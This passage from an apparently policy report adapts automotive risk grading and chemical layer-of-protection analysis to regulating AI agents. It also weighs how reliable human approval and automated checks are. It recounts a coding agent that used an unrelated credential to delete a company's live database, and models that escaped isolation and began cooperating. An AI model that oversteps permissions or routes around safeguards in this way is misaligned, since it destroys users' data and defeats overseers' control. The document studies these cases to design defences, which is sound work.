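The method is useful mainly because engineers grade a fault in a particular situation instead of giving the whole product one label. Jama Software gives the example of a car's heating system. If the heating fails, a cold cabin injures nobody, but the same hardware also clears the windscreen, and a driver who can't see the road is in danger. Similarly, a meeting tool may be harmless when it writes notes but risky when it emails them to clients.

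Engineers also allow for foreseeable misuse. NHTSA included distracted drivers because some drivers reportedly failed to pay attention despite the warnings in their manuals. A regulator grading the wholesaler's agent should likewise assume that a busy manager will give it a login with full access.

The severity classes would need replacing, because they cover only injuries. An agent that emptied a family's savings would be in class S0. The classes also do not rise with the number of people hurt, which may be acceptable for a fault in one car but not in an agent that thousands of people are using at once.

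Exposure is harder to adapt. Carmakers know roughly how much time cars spend on fast roads, but nobody has similar figures for how often an agent meets an ambiguous instruction, a customer with an unpaid bill or a malicious web page. If a fault could kill and nobody could control it, low exposure gives level B and high exposure gives level D. Without exposure figures, a regulator cannot choose between them. An attacker can also create the dangerous situation as often as they like.

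Agents' failure rates are just as poorly known. Engineers don't use failure rates to set the level. They assume that the fault happens, and use the level to decide how hard they must work to prevent it. They can then measure an electronic part's failure rate by testing thousands of copies. An agent's failure rate is harder to measure because it depends on the task, the wording of the instruction and the data it processes, and can change whenever the developer updates the model.

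The standard also does not cover many of an agent's failures, because nothing in the system has malfunctioned. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that contains the grading method, excludes a system's normal performance, so NHTSA left out cases in which working sensors misread the road. Similarly, nothing has malfunctioned when an agent deletes the record of a customer who still owes money.

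Until there are better figures, a cautious regulator can leave out exposure and assume the dangerous situation will arise. NHTSA was similarly cautious about controllability. The standard gave no clear guidance for highly automated cars, some of which may have no steering wheel, so the agency put them in the worst class.

### Where a law can draw the line

Grading every tool would take a lot of work, so a law will usually need a simpler test for which tools it covers. The test can depend on what field the tool is used in, how independently it acts, or what it can do.

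#### By field of use

The EU's AI Act grades tools mostly by the field they are used in. Its high-risk uses, as the European Commission's *AI Act* summarises them, include sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan, and acting as a safety component in transport. Mistakes are much more serious in some fields than in others. A list also lets firms know early whether the law covers them. The Commission reviews this list every year and can propose additions.

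Cleaning a trade customer list is not one of the listed high-risk uses, so a supplier that sells the wholesaler's agent only for that job avoids the high-risk duties, even if the agent can delete every record it reads. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

A field-based test can also overstate the risk of a tool that has no particular field. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system that its developer presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the developer consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. An agent advertised for "all your office work" could therefore be high-risk even if its only customers were florists who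 used it to order stock. The draft is not binding. If the Commission adopts it, the developer could avoid the high-risk label by rewriting its advertisements, contracts and instructions, without changing what the software can do.

#### By independence

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, based on British law for self-driving vehicles. At the two lowest levels, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and its user is liable for most of the harm. At the highest level, the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and the developer bears more of the liability. Interface designed the levels mainly to help courts divide liability, but legislators could use them to decide which agents need safeguards.

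Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring an agent's agency separately from its intelligence. They look at how rigidly the agent keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles. They would train simple detectors, called linear probes, to measure each property from the model's internal activity, and use other probes to adjust that activity to raise or lower the property. Regulators could then set a limit for each field and an absolute ceiling to prevent society-wide disasters.

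If Boddy and Joseph's approach worked, it could restrain a capable agent without anyone having to predict what the agent might do. But they present no experiments and acknowledge that it still needs testing. A regulator would also need access to the inside of the model to check a developer's measurements.

Even with perfect measurements, an independence threshold would cover some harmless tools. A research agent might read published papers for three days without supervision, and the worst likely result would be a bad summary. The threshold would also miss a payroll tool that has no independence but sends 900 people's wages to the wrong accounts when a clerk presses a button.

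#### By action

A law could instead cover any tool that makes payments, deletes records or controls physical equipment. An inspector can check this from the tool's functions and permissions, which is easier than measuring its independence or working out what its developer intended.

This test would cover a phone app that deletes blurred photographs or pays a $2 parking fee. Setting a minimum amount would exclude the parking fee, but an agent could then stay under the minimum by splitting a $5,000 payment into fifty payments of $100. The test would also not cover an agent that ranks job applicants, because it doesn't make payments, delete anything or move machinery, even though its mistake can keep someone from getting a job. Nor would it cover an agent that emails the customer list to a stranger, unless the legislature had included sending messages among the actions that count.

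The action is still the best place to start for most AI tools, because it largely determines how fast the harm grows and whether anyone can reverse it. But the severity of the harm also depends on the field where the tool is used. Deleting an allergy record can do more harm than deleting a sales contact, even though the action is the same. A law could therefore use the action to decide which tools to examine and the field to decide how strictly to treat them. For decisions about people, such as hiring, the EU's list is the better test, because the harm comes from the decision itself.

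### Two questions for borderline tools

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, offer two questions for deciding when to make firms manage the risks of an AI tool:

1. Would a human doing a similar task warrant some kind of risk regulation? If so, they presume that the AI tool should have rules too.
2. If not, what is the worst that can happen because of the AI?

The law requires pharmacists to have a licence, so the first question suggests rules for an agent that dispenses medicines. It suggests none for the wholesaler's agent, because clerks who tidy customer lists don't need a licence. But the agent, unlike a clerk, works too fast for a colleague to notice a mistake.

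Coglianese and Crum give three examples of the harm an AI tool could do. A poor film recommender might lose a streaming service some customers, a chatbot might produce racial slurs or threaten people, and a robotic pizza delivery car might cause accidents near college campuses. They stress that the harm depends on the tool's surroundings as well as the tool itself, so it can change with what the tool is connected to. A chatbot connected to a bank account, for example, could do more harm than insulting someone.

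It helps to require a believable account of each step from the fault to the harm, because a pessimist can imagine a catastrophe for almost any tool. Coglianese and Crum recommend ordinary risk analysis and cost-benefit analysis, and they would compare the tool's mistakes with those people already make. That comparison matters when deciding whether to allow a tool, but it should not lower the consequence grade, because a medical agent that makes fewer fatal mistakes than doctors can still kill someone.

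### Grading three tools

A simple scale can combine the five factors. The scale and the three tools are invented, and severity sets the starting grade:

- 1 for an inconvenience or a small loss;
- 2 for a loss that hurts but that the person can recover from, such as a month's pay;
- 3 for death, serious injury or financial ruin.

The regulator adds one grade if at least two of the other four factors are at the high end, so the highest possible grade is 4. If a tool can fail in several ways, the regulator uses the highest grade among those failures.

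| | Meeting summariser | Shopping agent with a card | Customer-records agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible failure | Emails notes of a discount that nobody agreed to | Buys gift cards for a criminal after reading a malicious web page | Deletes 6,000 customers, some with guarantee claims |
| Severity | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| People affected | Low: nine people at the meeting | High: thousands of users | High: thousands of customers |
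| Reversibility | Low: someone sends a correction | Low: money is replaceable | High: the records are gone |
| Speed | Low: people read the notes before they act | High: seconds | High: minutes |
| Third parties | Low: mostly the user's own staff | Low: mostly users | High: the customers |
| Consequence grade | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The meeting summariser gets the lowest grade because people can spot a mistake in the notes before it does much harm. The same software would get a grade of 3 if it summarised a meeting about which employees to dismiss and sent the notes to the whole company. The severity would rise to 2, nobody could undo the disclosure, and the harm would fall on employees who were not at the meeting.

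The shopping agent has 200,000 users, and its debit card gives it access to about a month of each user's pay. In a trial with 50 users, only its speed would be at the high end, so the grade would be 2. False orders to small traders would also give a grade of 2 in the full market. They affect many third parties quickly, but the severity is 1 because each trader loses only $40. The gift-card fraud is worse, so it sets the grade.

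The customer-records agent's grade depends mainly on what is in the records. If they contain only sales contacts, the severity falls to 1 and the grade to 2. If a hospital uses the same software on patients' allergy records, the severity is 3 and the grade is 4.

Regulators may disagree about some of these scores. For example, one regulator could reasonably treat a lost guarantee claim as a small loss, which would lower the wholesaler's grade from 3 to 2. Jama Software notes that engineers in the car industry can also disagree about a component's rating without either side being wrong, and that the reasoning behind the rating is what counts. A regulator should therefore publish the failure it had in mind along with the grade, so that suppliers can challenge it and hospitals can see whether it applies to their own records.

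## Counting the protection the surrounding system already gives

A consequence grade measures how bad a tool's failures could be, but not how often they will hurt anyone, which depends largely on what surrounds the tool. Two wholesalers might buy the same record-cleaning agent. One backs up its database every night and practises restoring it. The other made a single backup two years ago and has since lost it. If the agent wrongly deletes customers' guarantee claims, the first firm can restore them in an hour, but the second can't recover them. A law requiring the same extra safeguards from both would either burden the first firm with protection it doesn't need or leave the second firm's customers exposed.

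Human approval can't replace the copy. Safin and Balta point out that whether anyone can reverse an action depends on the action itself and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorised it. They also argue that an agent working with less supervision needs narrower powers, because people have fewer chances to correct it. A regulator therefore has to weigh several very different kinds of protection together.

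### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers faced this problem in the 1990s. A petrol tank may have a level gauge, an alarm, an operator who can close a valve, an automatic cut-off, and a wall around it to hold a spill. Engineers and managers disagreed about how much protection was enough, and sometimes the loudest or most persistent person won, according to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). The book, by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety, was the first textbook on a method that several companies had developed separately to settle such arguments.

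Some of those companies wanted a defence against unnecessary rules. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) explains that some early standards would have set a minimum reliability for automatic shutdown systems based on how bad an accident could be, with little regard for the plant's other protection. Opponents of a mandate for AI tools similarly complain that legislators don't know what a firm already does.

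The method deals with one accident at a time, with one cause and one consequence. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop a failure from becoming harm even when the others have failed. Engineers estimate how often the dangerous event will happen, then multiply by each layer's chance of failing when it is needed:

H = D × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

H is the number of harms a year, D is the number of dangerous actions a year, and each p is one layer's chance of failing. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The residual risk is the frequency and severity of the harm that still gets through. If H is higher than the rate the company has decided to tolerate, the company has to add or improve a layer.

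### The customer-records agent

The figures in this example are invented. The wholesaler's agent attempts 20 dangerous deletions a year, such as removing a customer who still has a claim under guarantee. The limit on its permissions fails to stop 10% of them, so two get through. The manager mistakenly approves half of those, so one deletion a year reaches the database. The firm tests its backups, but they still fail 5% of the time.

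20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05

The wholesaler can expect 0.05 harms a year, or one every 20 years. If the regulator tolerates only 0.01 a year, the wholesaler needs another layer that fails at most 20% of the time (0.01 ÷ 0.05). A two-day delay before any deletion becomes final might be enough.

With no tested backups, the figure rises to one harm a year, and the extra layer must fail no more than 1% of the time. Few single safeguards are that reliable. It would probably be cheaper for the wholesaler to start testing its backups.

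The tolerable rate should depend on the consequence grade. If the database held only sales contacts, the regulator might tolerate one loss every ten years. The wholesaler would then need no extra layer and could stop asking the manager for approval, because 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 losses a year, which just meets that limit. But if a hospital used the same agent on allergy records, a doctor could prescribe the wrong drug before anyone noticed that a record was missing, so the backups might give no protection.

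| Setting | Tolerable harms a year | Harms a year with existing layers | Highest failure rate for an extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales contacts, tested backups | 0.1 | 0.05 | No extra layer needed |
| Guarantee claims, tested backups | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Guarantee claims, no tested backups | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Allergy records, backups too slow to help | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The calculation also depends on how a layer fails. Multiplying by 0.1 is right for a permission limit that misses a tenth of dangerous commands, perhaps because it covers nine of the ten ways to delete a record. But some limits work perfectly until somebody changes a setting, and then block nothing. Bridges and colleagues warn that the usual formula overstates the harm when a layer like this has to act much more often than anyone tests it.

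If the wholesaler checks its limit once a year, a limit that breaks at a random moment will stay broken for six months on average. A limit that is broken a tenth of the time therefore breaks about 0.2 times a year. The first bad deletion to get past it would reveal the fault. If the firm then repaired it immediately, 0.2 bad deletions a year would reach the manager instead of two. The final rate would be 0.005 harms a year, half the tolerable rate, so the wholesaler would not need the extra layer.

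### When one fault defeats two layers

The wholesaler might keep its backups in the same online account as its database. Suppose that in a tenth of permission failures, the credential that lets the agent delete the records also lets it delete the backups. In those cases the backups always fail, and in the rest they fail 0.05 of the time:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

The rate of harm nearly triples, from 0.05 to 0.145 a year, and the extra layer must now fail no more than 7% of the time. Better backup software would barely help, because even if the backups never failed for any other reason, the shared credential would cause 0.1 harms a year, ten times the tolerable rate. Giving the backups their own login would bring the rate back to 0.05 at very little cost.

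Layer of protection analysis normally gives no credit to a layer that shares a cause of failure with another. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, which uses a gas pipeline as its example, argues that this is too pessimistic when the layer still gives some protection, but that treating the layer as fully independent may be too optimistic. In the wholesaler's case, giving the backups full credit yields an estimate of 0.05 harms a year and giving them no credit yields one a year, while the true figure is 0.145.

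A regulator may still prefer to give no credit for the existing protection, because then nobody has to estimate how often the shared credential will matter. That number is hard to find, and someone could easily make it up. A firm that dislikes the result can separate the logins.

### The PocketOS deletion

The database deletion that Congressman Lieu recounted happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test version of the system when it encountered a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's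 data.

The agent looked for a credential and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. Crane didn't know that it also gave full control of the company's Railway account, including the live database. One command deleted the volume in nine seconds, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation.

According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted with it. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, which were his customers, reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

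Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the company had recovered all the data. He explained that Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane confirmed the recovery.

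The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company has since extended this to commands sent directly by software.

#### Counting PocketOS's layers

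Before the deletion, PocketOS could have listed four layers of protection: a separate test system, written rules against destructive commands, a token meant only for web addresses, and backups. An analyst who assumed that each layer failed independently 10% of the time would have expected one dangerous deletion in 10,000 to do lasting damage. But the token alone defeated three of the four layers, because it worked on both the test and live systems, allowed far more than its purpose required, and could delete the backups.

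The written rules also deserved little credit. Crane counts two sets, Cursor's own and his company's, and says both failed at once. Both were text that the same model had to read and obey, so an analyst should count them as one layer of protection at most. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice, and that the systems an agent connects to have to enforce the limits.

PocketOS did not know about the copies that saved the data, and they would not have helped with every deletion. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted the contents of a database asked for the same recovery. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume and Railway had a safeguard for that. A regulator should therefore count a backup as protection only against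 the failures it can repair.

The rental firms recovered all their data but still went a Saturday without bookings. The offsite copies therefore worked if the analysis counts only permanent data loss as harm, but failed if it also counts a day without bookings. The regulator has to define the harm before anyone can calculate how likely a layer of protection is to stop it.

### Agents that look for another way

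Failure rates for safeguards are less stable with AI tools than with equipment, because an AI agent can search for a way around a safeguard, as the PocketOS agent did. A permission limit might fail one time in ten with an agent that stops when the software refuses a command, and far more often with one that looks for another credential. A firm could therefore weaken this layer of protection by switching to a more persistent model, even if it left the permission limit unchanged.

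Isolation has the same problem. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they were running with reduced safeguards and that agents meant to work separately had begun to help one another.

A supplier should get no credit for isolation just because its tool runs on a separate machine. The regulator should ask whether anyone has tested the isolation with a model at least as capable as the one inside it. An agent that cleans customer records has much less reason to break out than a model trying to solve hacking problems, so its isolation may still deserve some credit. But the supplier should retest the isolation whenever it changes the model.

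### Many agents built on one model

If 1,000 wholesalers use the record-cleaning agent and each suffers an average of 0.01 harms a year, the total is ten harms a year. If the failures were independent, they would be scattered through the year, and the supplier's staff could help each customer in turn. But all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and a faulty update could make them all misread "dead account" on the same morning. If that happened once a century and harmed every wholesaler, the average would still be ten harms a year.

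The average doesn't show how much less help each customer would get if many needed it at once. If an employee needs an hour to restore one customer's records, 1,000 customers would keep the supplier's twelve staff busy for about two weeks. A backup that works well for one wholesaler may come too late for most of them. The regulator should therefore ask for a separate calculation of the risk from failures that affect all customers at once. The supplier could reduce that risk cheaply by giving each update to 20 customers first and waiting a few days before releasing it to the rest.

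Using one agent to check another raises the same difficulty. Suppose the supplier proposes a checking agent as the wholesaler's extra layer, and in tests it misses 20% of deliberately planted errors, which is just good enough. If both agents use the same model, the checker may share the misunderstanding that caused the bad deletion. If this happens in 30% of cases, and the checker misses the error in all of them, its real failure rate is 44% (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2). The wholesaler can then expect 0.022 harms a year, more than twice the tolerable rate.

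Chemical engineers have a similar rule for people. Bridges and colleagues say an analysis may count any one work team as protection only once for each accident. A regulator could apply the rule to models and give no credit to a checker built on the same model as the agent it checks. A checker built on a different developer's model would be better, though models trained on similar material may still make some of the same mistakes.

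### How far to trust the figures

Nobody has reliable figures for how often AI tools fail. Even the figures for valves and alarms, which engineers have collected for decades, are rough. Bridges and colleagues say each one can usually be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They cite nuclear power as a warning. To get a licence, American plants had to show that the chance of a core meltdown was one in a million per reactor per year, and all the calculations produced that answer. By their count, the world's commercial reactors have had at least five meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, which is more than 500 times the predicted rate.

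The wholesaler's result is very sensitive to such errors. The agent would cause 0.8 harms a year if all four figures were twice as high, and 0.003 if they were all half as high. The tolerable rate of 0.01 lies between the two, so the wholesaler cannot tell from the calculation whether it needs another layer. Bridges and colleagues expect the errors to go in the same direction rather than cancel out, because the same managers look after every layer, and a firm that neglects its backups has probably neglected its logins too.

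The method is more reliable for comparing safeguards than for estimating how often harm will occur. Removing the tested backups makes the harm 20 times as frequent whether the agent attempts five dangerous deletions a year or 500. Moving the backups to a separate login clearly helps, even if nobody knows exactly how often the shared login would cause problems. Bridges and colleagues advise companies to trust these comparisons and not the estimated frequencies.

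This is a reason not to make a figure such as 0.01 harms a year a legal pass mark. A supplier that calculated 0.011 could pass by slightly adjusting one assumption. Some chemical companies use a simpler test, described by CCPS, that requires a set number of independent layers for each category of accident. A regulator could do the same with consequence grades, requiring, for example, one layer at grade 2 and three at grade 4. Firms could still argue about what counts as a layer, but an inspector can check for a shared login much more easily than verify a probability.

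### What firms claim for their own layers

Every layer that a regulator credits can save the firm from paying for another, so firms have a reason to exaggerate how much protection their layers give. There is some evidence from Britain of how firms behave when they do their own analysis. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people and causing about £1 billion of damage. Operators of similar sites later sent layer of protection analyses to the safety regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them.

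Many of the studies failed to show that their layers were independent. Often the same level gauge or controller seemed to be part of more than one layer. Firms copied failure rates from a published standard without showing that they applied to their own sites. Only one study tested how much its result depended on its assumptions. One company multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which cut the calculated risk to a tenth. The reviewers said that neither factor belonged in the analysis.

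Chambers and colleagues worked only from the documents and did not know the sites, so the firms may have had answers to some of these criticisms. Despite their errors, 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or better automatic system to prevent overfilling. A firm can still find a weakness it had not considered, even when it does the analysis badly.

The reviewers also note that the industry's standard limits exaggeration. A firm could not claim a failure rate below 0.1 for an alarm or shutdown system that had not been built to the standard, even if a detailed calculation gave a lower one. Several of the studies used lower rates anyway. Under a similar limit for AI tools, no safeguard could reduce the calculated harm by more than a factor of ten unless the firm had strong evidence for a larger reduction.

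### Evidence to ask for before giving credit

Before a regulator counts a safeguard as a layer, the firm should supply:

- a description of the exact failure that the safeguard stops, and how quickly it has to work;
- a list of everything it shares with other layers, including logins, models, servers and staff;
- the results of tests on the whole layer, including the failures;
- the name of the person who maintains it, and the changes that would require a new test.

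Testing the whole layer matters because the weak point is often outside the device. Bridges and colleagues describe studies of pressure relief valves, which failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But the chance that somebody had left a nearby shut-off valve closed was between 1% and 4%, even where it was tagged as sealed open. A relief valve can't release pressure if the shut-off valve is closed. Similarly, reliable backup software is useless if an employee has pointed it at the wrong database. The supplier should therefore have to restore a customer's records and check that they are complete, not merely show that the backup program ran.

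A firm needs at least 59 test restorations, all successful, to claim with 95% confidence that its backups fail at most 5% of the time. If they failed 5% of the time, 59 successes in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The claim holds only if the tests resemble real failures.

| Failure rate the firm claims | Tests needed in a row without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 |
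| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

A program that restores a copy every night would finish 59 tests in two months. Ordinary use would take far longer, because only one bad deletion a year reaches the wholesaler's backups. Twenty a year reach the permission limit, so its log would provide useful evidence fairly soon. Testing the manager is harder, since people may pay more attention when they know someone is checking them.

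Regulators should also collect near misses, cases in which only the last layer or two prevented harm or someone found a layer that had already failed. Bridges and colleagues think a company should report between 20 and 100 near misses for each loss, but they estimate that the chemical industry reports about two. Railway had an earlier warning. In a forum thread called *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the command had deleted it permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the dashboard. If Railway had then extended the recovery period to all deletions, PocketOS could have undone its agent's deletion in minutes.

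Credit should expire when the facts behind it change. A new model, a login with wider access or a move to another hosting company could invalidate old test results. A firm's own results should also override any standard figure. If the wholesaler's last three attempts to restore its data failed, it should get no credit for backups, even if the same software works well elsewhere.

### Whether credit favours large firms

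Producing all this evidence is another fixed cost that is hardest for small firms to bear. A large company can employ specialists to write the analysis and argue with the regulator, while one of the twelve people at the wholesaler's supplier would have to learn the method. Reed and colleagues note that some risks appear only when products from different companies interact, so the supplier might also need information that its model developer and hosting company prefer to keep secret. A large company that owns the model, the servers and the app already has most of that information.

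Small firms would not benefit much if regulators refused to give any developer credit for protection the surrounding system already provides. A small supplier would have to buy every safeguard on the regulator's list, including those that duplicate its customers' nightly backups. Large companies could afford the duplicates more easily.

Standard credits would help more. The regulator could publish cautious failure rates for common safeguards that meet a short checklist, such as 0.1 for a backup under a separate login with a successful restoration every month. The supplier would not have to do any statistics. With a rate of 0.1 for its backups, the wholesaler's agent would be counted as causing 0.1 harms a year, and the extra layer could fail no more than 0.1 of the time. A firm that proved a rate of 0.05 could use an extra layer that failed twice as often. Small firms with less evidence would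 still face a stricter limit, but they would know it in advance.

Hosting companies could also test a safeguard once on behalf of all their customers. If Railway showed an inspector that its 48-hour undo period worked for every kind of volume deletion, thousands of small firms could claim credit for it without repeating the tests. Each firm would still have to check the parts that depend on it, such as whether it would notice a deletion within 48 hours.

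The regulator can also limit how many firms need an analysis. Bridges and colleagues say that some of the method's creators expected companies to use it for only 1% to 5% of the accidents they identified, and they consider its spread to nearly every accident a waste. For AI tools, a low consequence grade could be enough to exempt a supplier. A firm selling only a meeting summariser would then need no analysis. A twelve-person firm whose agent can delete patients' allergy records would still have to produce the evidence, because the firm's small size doesn't reduce the risk to patients.

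## Finding out what human approval can and cannot catch

Laws on AI require human approval more often than any other safeguard. It is easy to write into a statute, and it reassures people who dislike the idea of software acting alone. But it gives no protection if the reviewer approves everything, and a log of approvals looks the same whether the reviewer studied each request or clicked through them all.

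### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer is likely to catch a dangerous action only under certain conditions. For the wholesaler's sales manager, they are:

1. The manager can see what the agent is about to do. "Run clean-up step 4?" reveals almost nothing, while "Delete 212 customers, nine of them with goods under guarantee?" reveals the problem.
2. The manager understands the request well enough to recognise a bad one.
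3. There is time to look up a customer before answering.
4. The manager can refuse without getting into trouble for holding up the job.
5. Requests are rare enough for each one to get some thought.

The first two conditions are harder to meet than they look. Suppose the agent at PocketOS had asked whether it could delete a storage volume to fix a problem in the test system. An employee who believed, as the founder did, that the access token only managed web addresses might have seen no danger in approving the deletion.

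Explaining more to the reviewer helps only some of the time. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations of an AI's reasoning reduced over-reliance on it for easy decisions but not for hard ones. An explanation might help the manager notice that a "dead" customer placed an order last week. It would probably help less in deciding whether a guarantee still covers roof tiles from 2019.

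### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, looked for it in a game played for real money, which they had outlined a year earlier in *Overtrust in Algorithms*. One player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to a partner, and the game triples any money handed over. The partner then keeps everything or returns half. Handing over $10 brings back $15 or nothing, so it pays on average only if the partner shares more than two-thirds of the time.

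The players change partners every round. In one round, the first player gets advice based on the new partner's past decisions, labelled as coming from either an expert or an AI. Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing the advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the information they had and their own judgement, often with bad effects on others as well as themselves.

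In the game as described, each player received advice only once, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the result. A reviewer may defer to an agent even on the first request of the day.

People also differ in how much they defer to AI. Küper and Krämer (2025), in *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, had 250 people sort pictures by art period with advice from an AI. Their trust in the advice varied with how inclined they were to trust technology in general, how much they enjoyed using it and how much in control of it they felt. That trust affected how much they relied on the advice. The same approval screen may therefore work well for one manager and badly for another.

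Experts can make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. The doctors classified images of skin lesions and could change their answers after seeing an AI's advice, some of which the researchers had made wrong. Doctors who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). Those who were initially right kept their answer despite incorrect advice 86% of the time (487 of 569). With 139 answers corrected and 82 spoiled, average accuracy rose by only 1%.

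Unlike most people who approve an agent's actions, these doctors knew the subject well and had committed to an answer before the AI gave its own. A sales manager who sees "delete this customer?" starts from the agent's answer and may never form a separate one. Asking the manager to decide first would help, but the manager would then have to redo much of the agent's work.

The wider evidence is similarly mixed. *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch's survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, finds that people may underuse good AI systems and rely too much on poor ones. Lawmakers cannot assume that reviewers will always accept a machine's suggestion, or that they will usually know when to reject it.

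### When an agent keeps asking

Approving an agent's actions is more tedious than taking advice, because the requests keep coming and nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

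A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 of 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve those 97. Measuring how well people review requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers using Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, but approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Tiredness or habit made the testers worse, but most missed the dangerous command even when they were fresh.

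An automated check, which uses another AI model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well.

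These results call for some caution because Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it can work longer without interruption. The testers were also protecting a made-up project, and someone protecting their own company's database might check more carefully. But they would have to do far better than the testers to match even the manager in the wholesaler's calculation, who was assumed to stop half of the bad deletions.

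Outside the experiment, many users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. A law that required approval for every action would have to forbid these settings, and the people who use them now would probably approve requests the fastest.

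Anthropic made the automated check the default for several of its paid plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent in Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

#### What people are better at catching

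Users of Claude Code pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans.

A user reviewing a plan can also judge whether it matches what they meant, which they know better than any software. For example, a user who said "clean up" knows whether that included deleting things. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, Anthropic's automated check let 17% through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

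The wholesaler's agent could therefore ask one question before it starts: "I will treat a customer as dead after two years without an order. Is that right?" The manager may remember the guarantee claims then, but is much less likely to when asked to approve the 400th deletion. Approving the plan would not help if the agent later departed from it, as the PocketOS agent did when it looked for another credential. Limits on the agent's permissions are needed to prevent that.

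### The 2018 crash in Arizona

Some safeguards rely on a person to watch a machine and step in when something goes wrong. This is weaker than requiring approval in one respect, because a supervised action goes ahead even if the reviewer is distracted, whereas an action that needs approval waits.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car had been in autonomous mode for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road.

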